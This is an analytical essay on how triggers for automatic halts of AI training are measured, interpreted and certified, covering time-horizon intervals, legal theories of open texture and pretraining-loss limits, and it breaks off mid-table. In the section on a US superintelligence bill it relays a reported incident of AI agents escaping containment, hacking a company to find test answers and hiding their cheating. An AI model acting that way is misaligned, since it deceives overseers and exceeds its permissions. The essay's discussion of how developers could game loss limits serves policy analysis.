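# Who runs and certifies the tests behind automatic AI halts

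## What an automatic halt leaves for people to do

A self-executing halt is a rule that requires the training of AI models to stop once a stated condition is met, without any further decision. This condition, called the trigger, has three parts: a measure, such as a model's score on a set of tests; a threshold, the value at which the halt begins; and a procedure for taking the measurement. The usual alternative is for a body, such as a regulator or a company's board, to examine each new model and decide whether work on it may continue.

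In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the term to mean control over when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" on development. In the main passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he calls for an industry standard with a first limit, a metric that works across companies, and a concrete account of what developers must achieve before they go past the limit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply, presents the company's own data and lists drawbacks of Pachocki's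 preferred metric.

Automatic halts appeal partly because they are fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and that the length of software tasks the newest model could complete about half the time rose from roughly five hours to roughly twelve. A committee that meets quarterly would still have been discussing the older model. But an automatic rule saves only the time spent deliberating after a measurement. METR, the nonprofit that produced both estimates, typically needs at least one or two weeks to test a single model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

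People deciding whether to halt also face pressure not to. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) wrote that a pause might cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, and that a highly profitable model could tempt a company to continue despite the damage to its reputation. They added that regulators might have incentives not to enforce. A body that decides case by case has to resist these pressures when stopping costs the most, whereas a rule that everyone accepted a year earlier leaves less to argue about. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) similarly argued that a concrete metric is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case (an argument that a model is safe enough), though they also sketched how a developer might game the metric.

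A known limit also lets developers plan, and people who disagree about what is coming can still agree to it. It gives a safeguard to those who expect a dangerous capability next year, and if the capability never arrives, as others expect, the rule requires little beyond the testing.

The case for the deciding body is that nobody yet knows where to set the threshold. Alaga and Schuett counted flexibility as a benefit of the loosest version of their scheme. People can decline to pause if a model turns out less dangerous than its test results suggested, and can do more than pause if it turns out worse. A fixed threshold allows neither, and whether an automatic rule is worth that loss of flexibility depends largely on how much decision-making it removes. The two best-known designs suggest that it removes less than one might hope.

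### Two designs and their gaps

Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has capability X must have protections Y in place, and if necessary must delay release or further development until it does. Holden Karnofsky explained the framework in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His worked example is a model that could coach a malicious amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He specified an amateur with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and suggested a chance of success above 10 percent.

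Determining whether a model meets the description is difficult because nobody can run the direct experiment, which would involve amateurs producing and releasing a weapon. Testers use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology, and someone has to judge what a good score implies. Karnofsky suggested a buffer, so that the "then" part of an if-then commitment applies when the capability looks near. People still have to judge how near it must be, and whether the developer's protections are good enough, since a developer with adequate protections need not stop at all. Karnofsky treated how to ensure that people run the tests correctly and interpret the results reasonably as a separate question.

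The companies' own versions were looser. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observed that their thresholds left a lot of room for interpretation. OpenAI's, at the time, depended partly on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to people with basic training. Google's 2024 framework, which the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes, allowed the company to respond to a reached threshold by either pausing development or adding protocols, such as more precise tests. Karnofsky also accepted that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, releasing a developer if a rival outside the scheme came close to building something more capable; applying such a clause would require someone to decide what counts as close.

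Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing is closer to a self-executing halt. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and pause too. Researchers investigate, and work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold. The scheme has four versions, which differ mostly in who does what.

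| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, a third party or both | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
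| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | A regulator |

None of the four defines "fail". Alaga and Schuett called the definition one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme, but left it open, along with the question of which models count as "similar". Pausing is so intrusive that the threshold for failing should be high, but one set too high lets a dangerous model through. Developers would pause by rule, but Alaga and Schuett expected the decision to resume to require a holistic look at each case, and wrote that whoever makes it "will likely need discretion".

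That is in tension with their observation, which seems right, that developers might hesitate to give one auditor so much power, especially one who has to make subjective judgments. Developers might accept the risk if they trust the auditor, the tests are objective enough and their main competitors join. They would presumably be most willing to sign if the tests required the least judgment, but neither design gets very far towards such tests.

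### From a limit to a stop

Between an agreed limit and an idle data centre, people have to do six things.

1. Fix the wording. A legislature or regulator could do this, or the parties to a contract, or a single company writing its own policy.
2. Choose the version of the test suite, meaning the set of tasks, with scoring instructions, on which testers measure a model. The suite's authors could choose, or a standards body, or a government institute. In the mutual-auditor scheme the auditor develops and updates the tests, with input from the developers.
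3. Run the test. The developer's staff or outsiders could do it, and they need not be the people who wrote the suite. Much of the work is elicitation: getting the model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. A model that seems to lack a capability may show it under a different setup.
4. Settle results that people could read either way. The testers' own reviewers might do this, or a scientific panel. Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement sends disputes to an independent arbitrator.
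5. Certify. Certification is the official statement that a model has or has not reached the threshold, and the halt depends on it. The certifier could be an auditor, a regulator or an officer of the company. When the mutual auditor informs developers that a model has failed, that notice is the certificate.
6. Stop. The developer controls the training run and has to end it. Cloud companies could help by cutting off computing power, and a regulator could impose fines.

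Only the last step, from certificate to halt, is automatic. People carry out all the earlier steps, and they may have an interest in the result. Alaga and Schuett warned that developers who test their own models can, deliberately or not, run the tests so that the models stay below the danger threshold. A company in the lead might also dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals. Automating the last step addresses neither problem, and it probably raises the stakes of the earlier steps, because the halt now depends on a score instead of a vote.

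The grant-maker Open Philanthropy noted in a call for research proposals due in April 2025 that if-then commitments rely on accurate evaluations, and worried that the field was not mature enough to supply them.

### A 40-hour clause

To see the difficulty, suppose a law or an agreement includes the rule "training stops when any model reaches a time horizon of 40 hours on Suite version 1".

The time horizon is METR's measure. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. It does not describe how long the model itself works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they manage to complete. To find it, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying professionals to attempt it. It then runs the model on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time.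 In symbols, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is roughly

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the time horizon.

A model can succeed at some tasks and fail at others of similar length, so its time horizon is not a strict cutoff. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

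The clause names a suite version because changing the suite can change a model's estimate. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for existing models changed, and METR (2026) attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise between runs.

Suppose testers measure a model at 34 hours, with a 95% interval of 18 to 64. To get the interval, they recalculate the result many times on random resamples of the tasks and take the range that contains 95% of the recalculated values. Does training stop?

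Someone who goes by the central figure will say the limit has not been reached, because 34 is less than 40. Someone who thinks training should continue only if the testers can rule out 40 hours will say it has, because 64 is more than 40. If the recalculated values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 31% of them lie above the threshold, which is too large a share to ignore but not enough to conclude that the limit has been reached. Both readings fit the clause because it lacks a decision rule, a stated method for turning an uncertain measurement into "reached" or "not reached". Without one, nobody can tell from the text whether training stops. The terms "any model" and "training" are also uncertain because they have both clear and unclear cases, a property that legal philosophers call open texture.

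The invented interval is, if anything, narrower than real ones. METR (2026) described error bars that have historically extended about a factor of two in each direction, close to the spread here, and that are wider for newer models. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, Cotra reported about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. On the cautious reading, a 40-hour limit on METR's suite would have halted training in early 2026 because of a model whose best estimate was less than a third of the limit.

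A threshold can also be higher than a test suite can measure. In March, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks in its suite, none longer than 30 hours, so a result of 40 hours would have required extending the fitted curve past the longest task. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

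### What kind of discretion

Somebody will have to decide about the 34-hour model, and we would naturally say that this person has discretion, but the word covers quite different situations. In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin (1967) distinguished three of them while arguing against the view that judges are free to make new law whenever the rules run out.

Dworkin distinguished two weak senses of discretion from a strong one. In the first weak sense, an official has a standard to follow but must use judgment to apply it, as when a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. There may be a best answer, but the sergeant has to work out what it is. In the second weak sense, nobody can overrule the official. A second-base umpire decides whether the ball or the runner arrived first, and if the head umpire has no power to substitute his own view, the call stands even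 when it is wrong. In the strong sense, the official has no standard to follow, as when the lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any five men he likes. Others can still call the sergeant's choice stupid or malicious, but not disobedient.

All three arise with the 40-hour clause. If the drafters add that testers must use the best available tools, the testers have a standard to apply, and a reviewer could show that they applied it badly. Without that addition, a tester who picks a weak setup and gets 34 hours has broken no rule, even if a better setup would have given 45. The certifier's position depends instead on whether anyone can hear an appeal. If no one can, a certifier's wrong answer is final, even when the certifier has a detailed decision rule.

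The kinds can combine, and the bare clause allows the worst combination. If it only named a certifier, that person would have no standard for resolving the 34-hour result, and nobody could correct the outcome. Alaga and Schuett's remark about resuming work is harder to classify. They seem to have had in mind an expert weighing technical, social and organisational factors, which sounds like judgment under a standard, but the expert will have very little of a standard to apply until someone writes the safety threshold.

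Drafters can write a standard where none exists and provide for appeals where there is no review. Even then, a tester still faces the sergeant's original problem and has to work out whether this setup was really the best available for this model.

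## Why the wording of a trigger needs interpretation

The sergeant must first work out what "experienced" means, and the tester what "best available" means. Drafters can make this easier by defining such words more tightly, but philosophers have long argued about whether any definition could leave nothing to interpret. The question matters more for a self-executing halt than for most rules, because once the halt is in force, whether training stops depends only on its wording.

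### Definitions and their gaps

Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher, introduced the term "open texture" in a 1945 symposium paper, later reprinted as *Verifiability* (Waismann, 1968). One of his examples was gold, which chemists can define by a set of tests that settle every dispute in practice. But suppose someone found a substance that passed all the tests and also gave off a new kind of radiation. The definition would not settle whether it was gold, because nobody considered such a case when writing it. As Margalit summarised the argument in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can fix how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because we cannot foresee them all.

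Waismann distinguished vagueness from what he called open texture. "Heap" is vague because people already use it loosely, and a more exact rule could fix that. "Gold" has open texture because its use is settled but could still become unsettled, and no rule removes that possibility. Triggers have both problems. A drafter can fix a vague phrase like "several months" by writing "six months", but a definition of "model" that covers everything developers build today may not fit what they build next year.

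*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for blurring questions about meaning with questions about knowledge. The 40-hour clause can raise both. If testers cannot tell whether the 34-hour model has reached the limit, they lack knowledge, and running more tasks would narrow their interval. But if two 30-hour models can together finish 50-hour tasks, somebody has to decide whether "any model" covers the pair, because no amount of testing will settle that.

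### Vehicles in the park

H. L. A. Hart (1958) applied a similar idea to law in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. His example was a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. It plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart thought every rule has a core of clear cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones. The legal realists took the doubtful cases to show that laws cannot really be rules, and Hart replied that they exaggerated how much was in doubt.

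Hart returned to the subject in chapter VII of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he gave two reasons why legislators cannot avoid a penumbra of doubtful cases. They do not know every combination of facts the future will bring, and so they have not fully settled what they want. The legislators who made the park rule wanted peace and quiet. Until a child turned up with an electric toy car, they had no reason to consider how much quiet they would give up for the child's enjoyment. Rules of interpretation reduce the doubt but cannot end it, since they also use general words.

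In his reply, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), Lon Fuller argued that the core was less secure than Hart supposed. He imagined residents who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the rule was meant for it. He also imagined a rule that fines people for sleeping in a railway station. One man nods off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. Another settles down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the first man slept, yet the rule seems to be meant for the second. Fuller concluded that we interpret a provision by asking what the whole of it is meant to achieve, and that the usual meanings of single words are not enough.

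If read literally, the wording of an AI halt could easily prohibit safety work while leaving a developer free to make its system more capable. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a new federal agency that would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Removing a capability usually takes more training, so a clause that stops all "training" at the threshold would also stop the removal. A developer could also obey the clause to the letter, leave the model's weights alone, and still gain a great deal of capability by running many copies of the model with better tools.

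Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) contains what I would call, if the third person allowed it, the most useful answer for drafters.

Schauer treated a rule as a generalisation drawn from a purpose, so it will sometimes cover cases that fall outside the purpose and miss cases that fall within it. A restaurant's "no dogs" sign, meant to stop diners being disturbed, keeps out well-behaved dogs and lets in other nuisances. But if the staff asked each time whether a dog would disturb the diners, the sign would add nothing to its purpose. A rule binds people only if they follow it in some cases where its purpose alone would lead them to act differently.

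According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller insisted that a rule's language could never determine any outcome by itself. His truck example shows only that the words can give a bad answer, not that they give no answer.

Schauer's view suits automatic halts, which people adopt partly to resist pressure to continue. If certifiers may ask whether a halt would serve its purpose, they face that pressure again. Drafters would do better to consider the purpose themselves when they write the rule, include an exception for repair training, and accept that the rule will occasionally stop a harmless project.

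### The scorer's ruling

Even if the certifier has the last word, the limit is not simply whatever the certifier says it is. Hart makes the same point about supreme courts in *The Concept of Law*, comparing them to the scorer in a game, whose rulings are final but who still has a duty to apply the scoring rule.

At first the players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and they mostly agree. Then they appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. The players still make statements about the score, but these no longer settle it. The scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it as well as possible, so a ruling can be wrong even though it is final.

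Hart contrasted this with a different game, "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses. Players of an ordinary game can tolerate occasional bad rulings. If bad rulings become frequent, or the scorer stops trying to follow the rule, the players either stop accepting the rulings or are now playing scorer's discretion.

Suppose a certifier under the 40-hour clause receives a result of 90 hours, with an interval from 70 to 120, and certifies that the model has not reached the limit. If nobody can hear an appeal, training lawfully continues. But the certificate is false, and anyone who has seen the result can point that out, which gives the parties a reason to replace the certifier or add an appeal process. The idea that the limit is whatever the certifier says it is also doesn't help the certifier, who still has to decide whether the model has reached it.

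The argument is much weaker for the 34-hour model. Without a decision rule, either certificate would be consistent with the clause, so the result is left to the certifier's discretion from the start. A certifier can be wrong only where the wording is clear enough to rule out an answer, which is a good reason to examine how clear actual triggers are.

### OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, includes a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The framework's second version, from 2025, requires the company to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if it amounts to a superhuman research-scientist agent, or if it causes a "generational" improvement in models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for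 "several months".

The framework gives one example of a generational improvement, the step from the models o1 to o3, but doesn't define the term. Hart discussed this way of communicating a rule by example. If a father takes off his hat in church and tells his son to do the same, the boy has to work out which parts of the action matter, such as which hand his father used. Similarly, the framework's reader has to work out which of the many differences between o1 and o3 make the step generational.

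The trigger would clearly be met if, for a year, OpenAI's models produced a successor every four weeks, each as far ahead of the last as o3 was of o1 on every kind of task. Four months of monthly releases that were each far better at programming but barely better at anything else would be much harder to classify. Someone would have to decide whether one-sided progress is "generational" and whether four months is "several". They would also have to work out how much of the speed-up came from the models and how much from additional chips, because the trigger requires the model to have caused it.

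"Several" months could mean three or six. At five times the 2024 pace, three months bring 15 months' worth of progress and six bring 30, so two careful readers could halt development more than a year of progress apart. Specifying a number would settle this point, though not every dispute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, in the week that the company said it "may imminently meet" it.

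The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. One condition is that OpenAI itself judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Nearly every important word in that provision has many borderline cases, and the company interprets all of them. In August, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold. Someone at the company can presumably still make that judgment, but outsiders have little way to check whether that person is trying to apply the rule, as the scorer in Hart's game must.

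### The "precursor" traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a new department had written safety rules. Its central definition varies between accounts. In the sponsors' summary, superintelligence includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the bill as covering a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. A system that equalled skilled people at most office work, without surpassing them, would fit the first description but not the second.

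The bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Others include the capacity to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

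A system that ran the whole cycle of AI research without human involvement would clearly "automate" it. Current systems are harder to classify. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents that write code and run experiments while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic reported in August that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Readers could disagree about whether a quarter of the work is enough to call the process automated or whether machines must do all of it.

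Reason took the broader reading, under which the bill bans the leading companies' current products. It pointed out that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". Casar, however, told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. A follower of Fuller might use such statements to narrow the list, while a follower of Schauer would probably apply the words as written and leave Congress to amend them.

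The deception trait has the same difficulty. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. This is a very clear case of deception. But a chatbot that bluffs at poker also deceives a human, with the human's consent, and almost any capable model can do that. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, so developers would want to know how a court will interpret the trait before they train a model.

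### One model, one training run

Even a trigger with an exact threshold needs a definition of what the threshold applies to. Developers first train a model on a large body of data (pretraining), then fine-tune it, teach it to use tools and often release several variants. Some rules set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring it. Most estimates count only the final pretraining run, whereas the EU's AI Act uses a cumulative total that includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

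California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, used a numerical threshold to decide when a modified model counted as a new one. If a developer fine-tuned a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, it would have become a distinct covered model rather than a "derivative" of the original. Such a threshold is a sensible way to deal with vagueness, and most cases would fall clearly above or below it.

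It would not settle everything under the 40-hour clause. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the 34-hour model with 2 × 10^25 operations and the result measures 41 hours. Under the California line, this is still a version of the old model, which already has a certificate for 34 hours. It is unclear whether that certificate covers the new variant and, if the halt does apply, whether it stops work on this variant, on everything descended from the same pretraining run, or on every run at the company. Developers might also use the halt to generate synthetic data for a later model, which the EU would count towards training but most estimates would not. A drafter who anticipates these questions can answer each in a sentence.

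### When precision is worth the trouble

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) offers a way to decide how many of those sentences to write. In his terms, a rule has its content fixed before people act, as with a speed limit, and a standard gets its content afterwards, as when a court decides whether someone drove at a reasonable speed. Rules cost more to write. Standards cost more each time people have to predict what they require or a court has to apply them. In simplified form, a rule is the better choice when

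n × s > d

where d is the extra cost of settling the content in advance, s is the saving each time someone follows or applies it, and n is the number of times that happens.

People apply the trigger whenever they test a model, and developers consult it whenever they plan a training run, so it is used often even if a halt takes effect only once. For questions that arise every time, such as which variants need a test or how to treat an interval that straddles the threshold, a precise rule is therefore probably worth the extra drafting effort compared with a standard. The case for precision is weaker for types of system that nobody has built, because the drafters would be guessing and would have to redo the work each time the technology changed.

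Open texture therefore means that every trigger needs an interpreter. Some cases are still clear. A 90-hour result, for example, is over a 40-hour limit on any honest reading. Drafters can also reduce the number of borderline cases considerably. A limit on pretraining loss (a model's error in predicting held-out text) would leave far less room for argument than a trigger that uses the phrase "superhuman research scientist".

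Doubtful cases may also become clear fairly soon. If time horizons keep doubling about every three and a half months, they will grow from 20 hours to 80 in around seven months. A dispute over wording in that range would delay a halt set at 40 hours rather than block it, but seven months of further training could be what the halt was meant to prevent. To avoid this delay, drafters can specify that unsettled cases count as "reached". The certifier would then have to decide whether a case is unsettled, and a developer facing a halt would have a strong reason to argue that the threshold clearly has not been reached.

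## A limit on pretraining loss as the most mechanical trigger proposed

Pretraining loss, the metric Pachocki prefers for his common limits, is the best candidate for a measure that a computer could calculate directly from the model, without graders or elicitation. Using such a measure as the trigger might leave nobody anything to decide, which would resolve these disputes if they come from badly chosen triggers.

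A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate the loss, testers take a text that the model did not see in training, look up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

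where N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e^L, which is why L also goes by the name log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that, after "I", a model assigns 0.20 to "really", then 0.50 to "like" and 0.05 to "chocolate":

L = −(ln 0.20 + ln 0.50 + ln 0.05) / 3
L = (1.61 + 0.69 + 3.00) / 3 ≈ 1.77

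A model that gave "chocolate" a higher probability would have a lower loss. Anyone who runs this calculation with the same model and the same text will get almost exactly the same answer. Drafters could define the measure as the loss on one particular text. Unlike a time horizon, this measure would not require testers to estimate performance on a wider set of tasks, so the wide interval that made the 34-hour model hard to classify would disappear.

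### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most techniques in AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text. He wanted developers to compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. As a first step, he published OpenAI's measurements, although they show competitors more clearly where the company stands. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the point when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems.

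In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but writes that he does not know what they will be. That range includes a loss of ln 2 (0.693), at which the model assigns the correct next token a geometric average probability of one half. The equivalent figure for GPT-3.5 was about 37%.

Pachocki called for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", but he did not propose 0.7 as the limit, so somebody still has to choose the number. Developers would not cross the limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. That condition does not depend on loss. If a new monitor caught 80% of the sabotage researchers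 planted in a test, they could easily disagree about whether it was the successor Pachocki had in mind.

The choice of limit also depends on how fast loss is falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the losses OpenAI had published for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out data. They fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an internal model, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the earlier pace, a developer at 0.76 would need almost three years to reach 0.70. At the recent pace, it would need less than five months, which leaves little time to develop a new way of monitoring AI.

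gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggested a different explanation for the same data, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw did not claim to be certain, but thought METR should have treated this as the default explanation. If it is right, the decline will probably slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted this, but noted that OpenAI had admitted to having only a small amount of held-out data.

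A loss below the limit triggers the halt whatever caused it, so certifiers would not need to settle this argument. The people who set the limit would need to settle it, because they have to guess how much time the limit leaves.

### The text and the tokens

Suppose the developers skip the other measurements and agree on the simplest clause, "training stops when a base model's loss falls below 0.70", where a base model is the model at the end of pretraining. The clause does not specify which text the loss is measured on. OpenAI uses code from its own codebase and Anthropic uses its own data, so Kaplan warned that readers could compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. If each company kept its own text, each would in effect write its own test, and a company with messy, unusual code could train further before reaching the limit than one with repetitive code.

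A shared text would solve this, but the choice of text matters because loss depends partly on how closely the text resembles the model's training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) varied the training data between models, so it ruled out comparing them by loss on a fixed dataset and used ten benchmarks instead. Critics similarly objected to OpenAI's use of code because recent models train with more focus on code and so may look better than they are.

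In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the base models behind 19 reasoning models with published weights, using mixes of web text, code and miscellaneous data. His main result hardly changed with the mix, which is somewhat reassuring. Results on individual datasets did not always agree as closely, so a broad mixture would be safer than a single source.

Leaks would also matter less than they do for ordinary benchmarks. If the shared text got into a company's training data, the company's loss would fall and its halt would come sooner, so the company would have a good reason to keep the text out.

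The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, causes more trouble. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 1,000-character text. The negative logarithms add up to 200 for each model, but their tokenizers cut the text differently.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of negative logarithms | 200 | 200 |
| Tokens | 250 | 290 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Loss per character | 0.20 | 0.20 |

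The clause requires B to stop and allows A to continue. The gap between them equals more than eight months of progress on OpenAI's recent trend, although neither model is better than the other.

On the day Pachocki published, Davidmanheim wrote that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit on pretraining loss. Several OpenAI employees replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard.

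They were right about the adjustment, since dividing by characters instead of tokens gives both models 0.20. But the drafters have to convert the limit too. A limit of 0.70 per token is 0.175 per character with A's tokenizer and 0.203 with B's. Under the first figure both models may continue, and under the second both must stop. Tokenizer differences could also affect how drafters read the historical record, because Mowshowitz passed on a concern that OpenAI's chart might not correct for the company's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

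According to oaoage's summary in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), one of Kaplan's objections is that the training setup and evaluation format can change the measured loss. The format includes how much earlier text the model can see. A token deep inside a long file is usually easier to predict than one near the start, so testers who feed in whole files will get a lower loss than testers who cut them into short passages. The setup matters because developers often shrink each training update towards the end of pretraining, and loss drops as they do. A model measured shortly before that stage will look further from the limit than it would afterwards.

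Drafters can settle each of these points in advance with a sentence. This gives them the discretion that testers would otherwise have, but they can at least use it before anyone knows which company will gain.

### Making the score worse on purpose

Developers want a good score on most AI tests, but a developer close to a limit on pretraining loss wants a bad one. Larsen and colleagues showed how easy a bad score would be to get by imagining a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but it assigns a probability of zero to any token containing a Z. Since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, and it passes whatever the limit is.

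They admitted that this trick would be quite obvious and expected subtler versions. For example, a developer could train the model to assign tokens containing the letter a probability of one in a billion instead of zero. Each such token would then add about 20.7 to the sum. If one token in 200 contained the letter, the average would rise by about 0.10, and a model with a true loss of 0.66 would measure 0.76. If a small script put the missing letters back, users would hardly notice.

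A developer could also make the model less confident in all its predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose one model assigns three correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and ranks a wrong token first in the third case. Another assigns each correct token a probability of 0.5 and always ranks it first. The second model is more accurate, but its loss is 0.69, while the first model's is 0.47. Under a limit of 0.60, only the less accurate model would have to stop. An auditor could often correct for artificially low confidence by rescaling the probabilities, if the rule allowed it.

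Cases without obvious bad faith are harder. Larsen and colleagues asked what would happen if a company stopped training its models to predict the next token and switched, for example, to masked prediction, in which a model fills gaps using the text on both sides. That model has not learned to produce the probabilities in the formula, so it could score badly even if the company made the change for ordinary engineering reasons. They also mentioned odd changes to the tokenizer and training data that worsens the score in ways that are hard to undo. They thought it might be unclear what counts as gaming.

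Their remedy is to have competent auditors read the training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company has hidden. That extra training is elicitation, which a limit on loss was supposed to make unnecessary. The auditors would have to decide how much extra training is fair, and whether a company dropped a large collection of code because of its licence or to avoid the limit. A ban on "deliberate worsening" would give them a standard, but they would need judgment to apply it, as Dworkin's sergeant does when he picks his experienced men.

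None of this makes loss unusually easy to game. Davidmanheim thought it harder to game than most plausible alternatives, even though a company could easily sabotage its score on a known dataset. Larsen and colleagues expected people to notice egregious gaming, after which the parties could amend the standard. That seems plausible for the letter Z example, but rather less so for a change of training objective that has a credible engineering reason.

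### Kaplan's figures

In his reply, published on 4 December, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool. He objected mainly that it misses everything that happens after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures behind the objection, which combine OpenAI's loss figures with scores from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a single scale built from many benchmarks.

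| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
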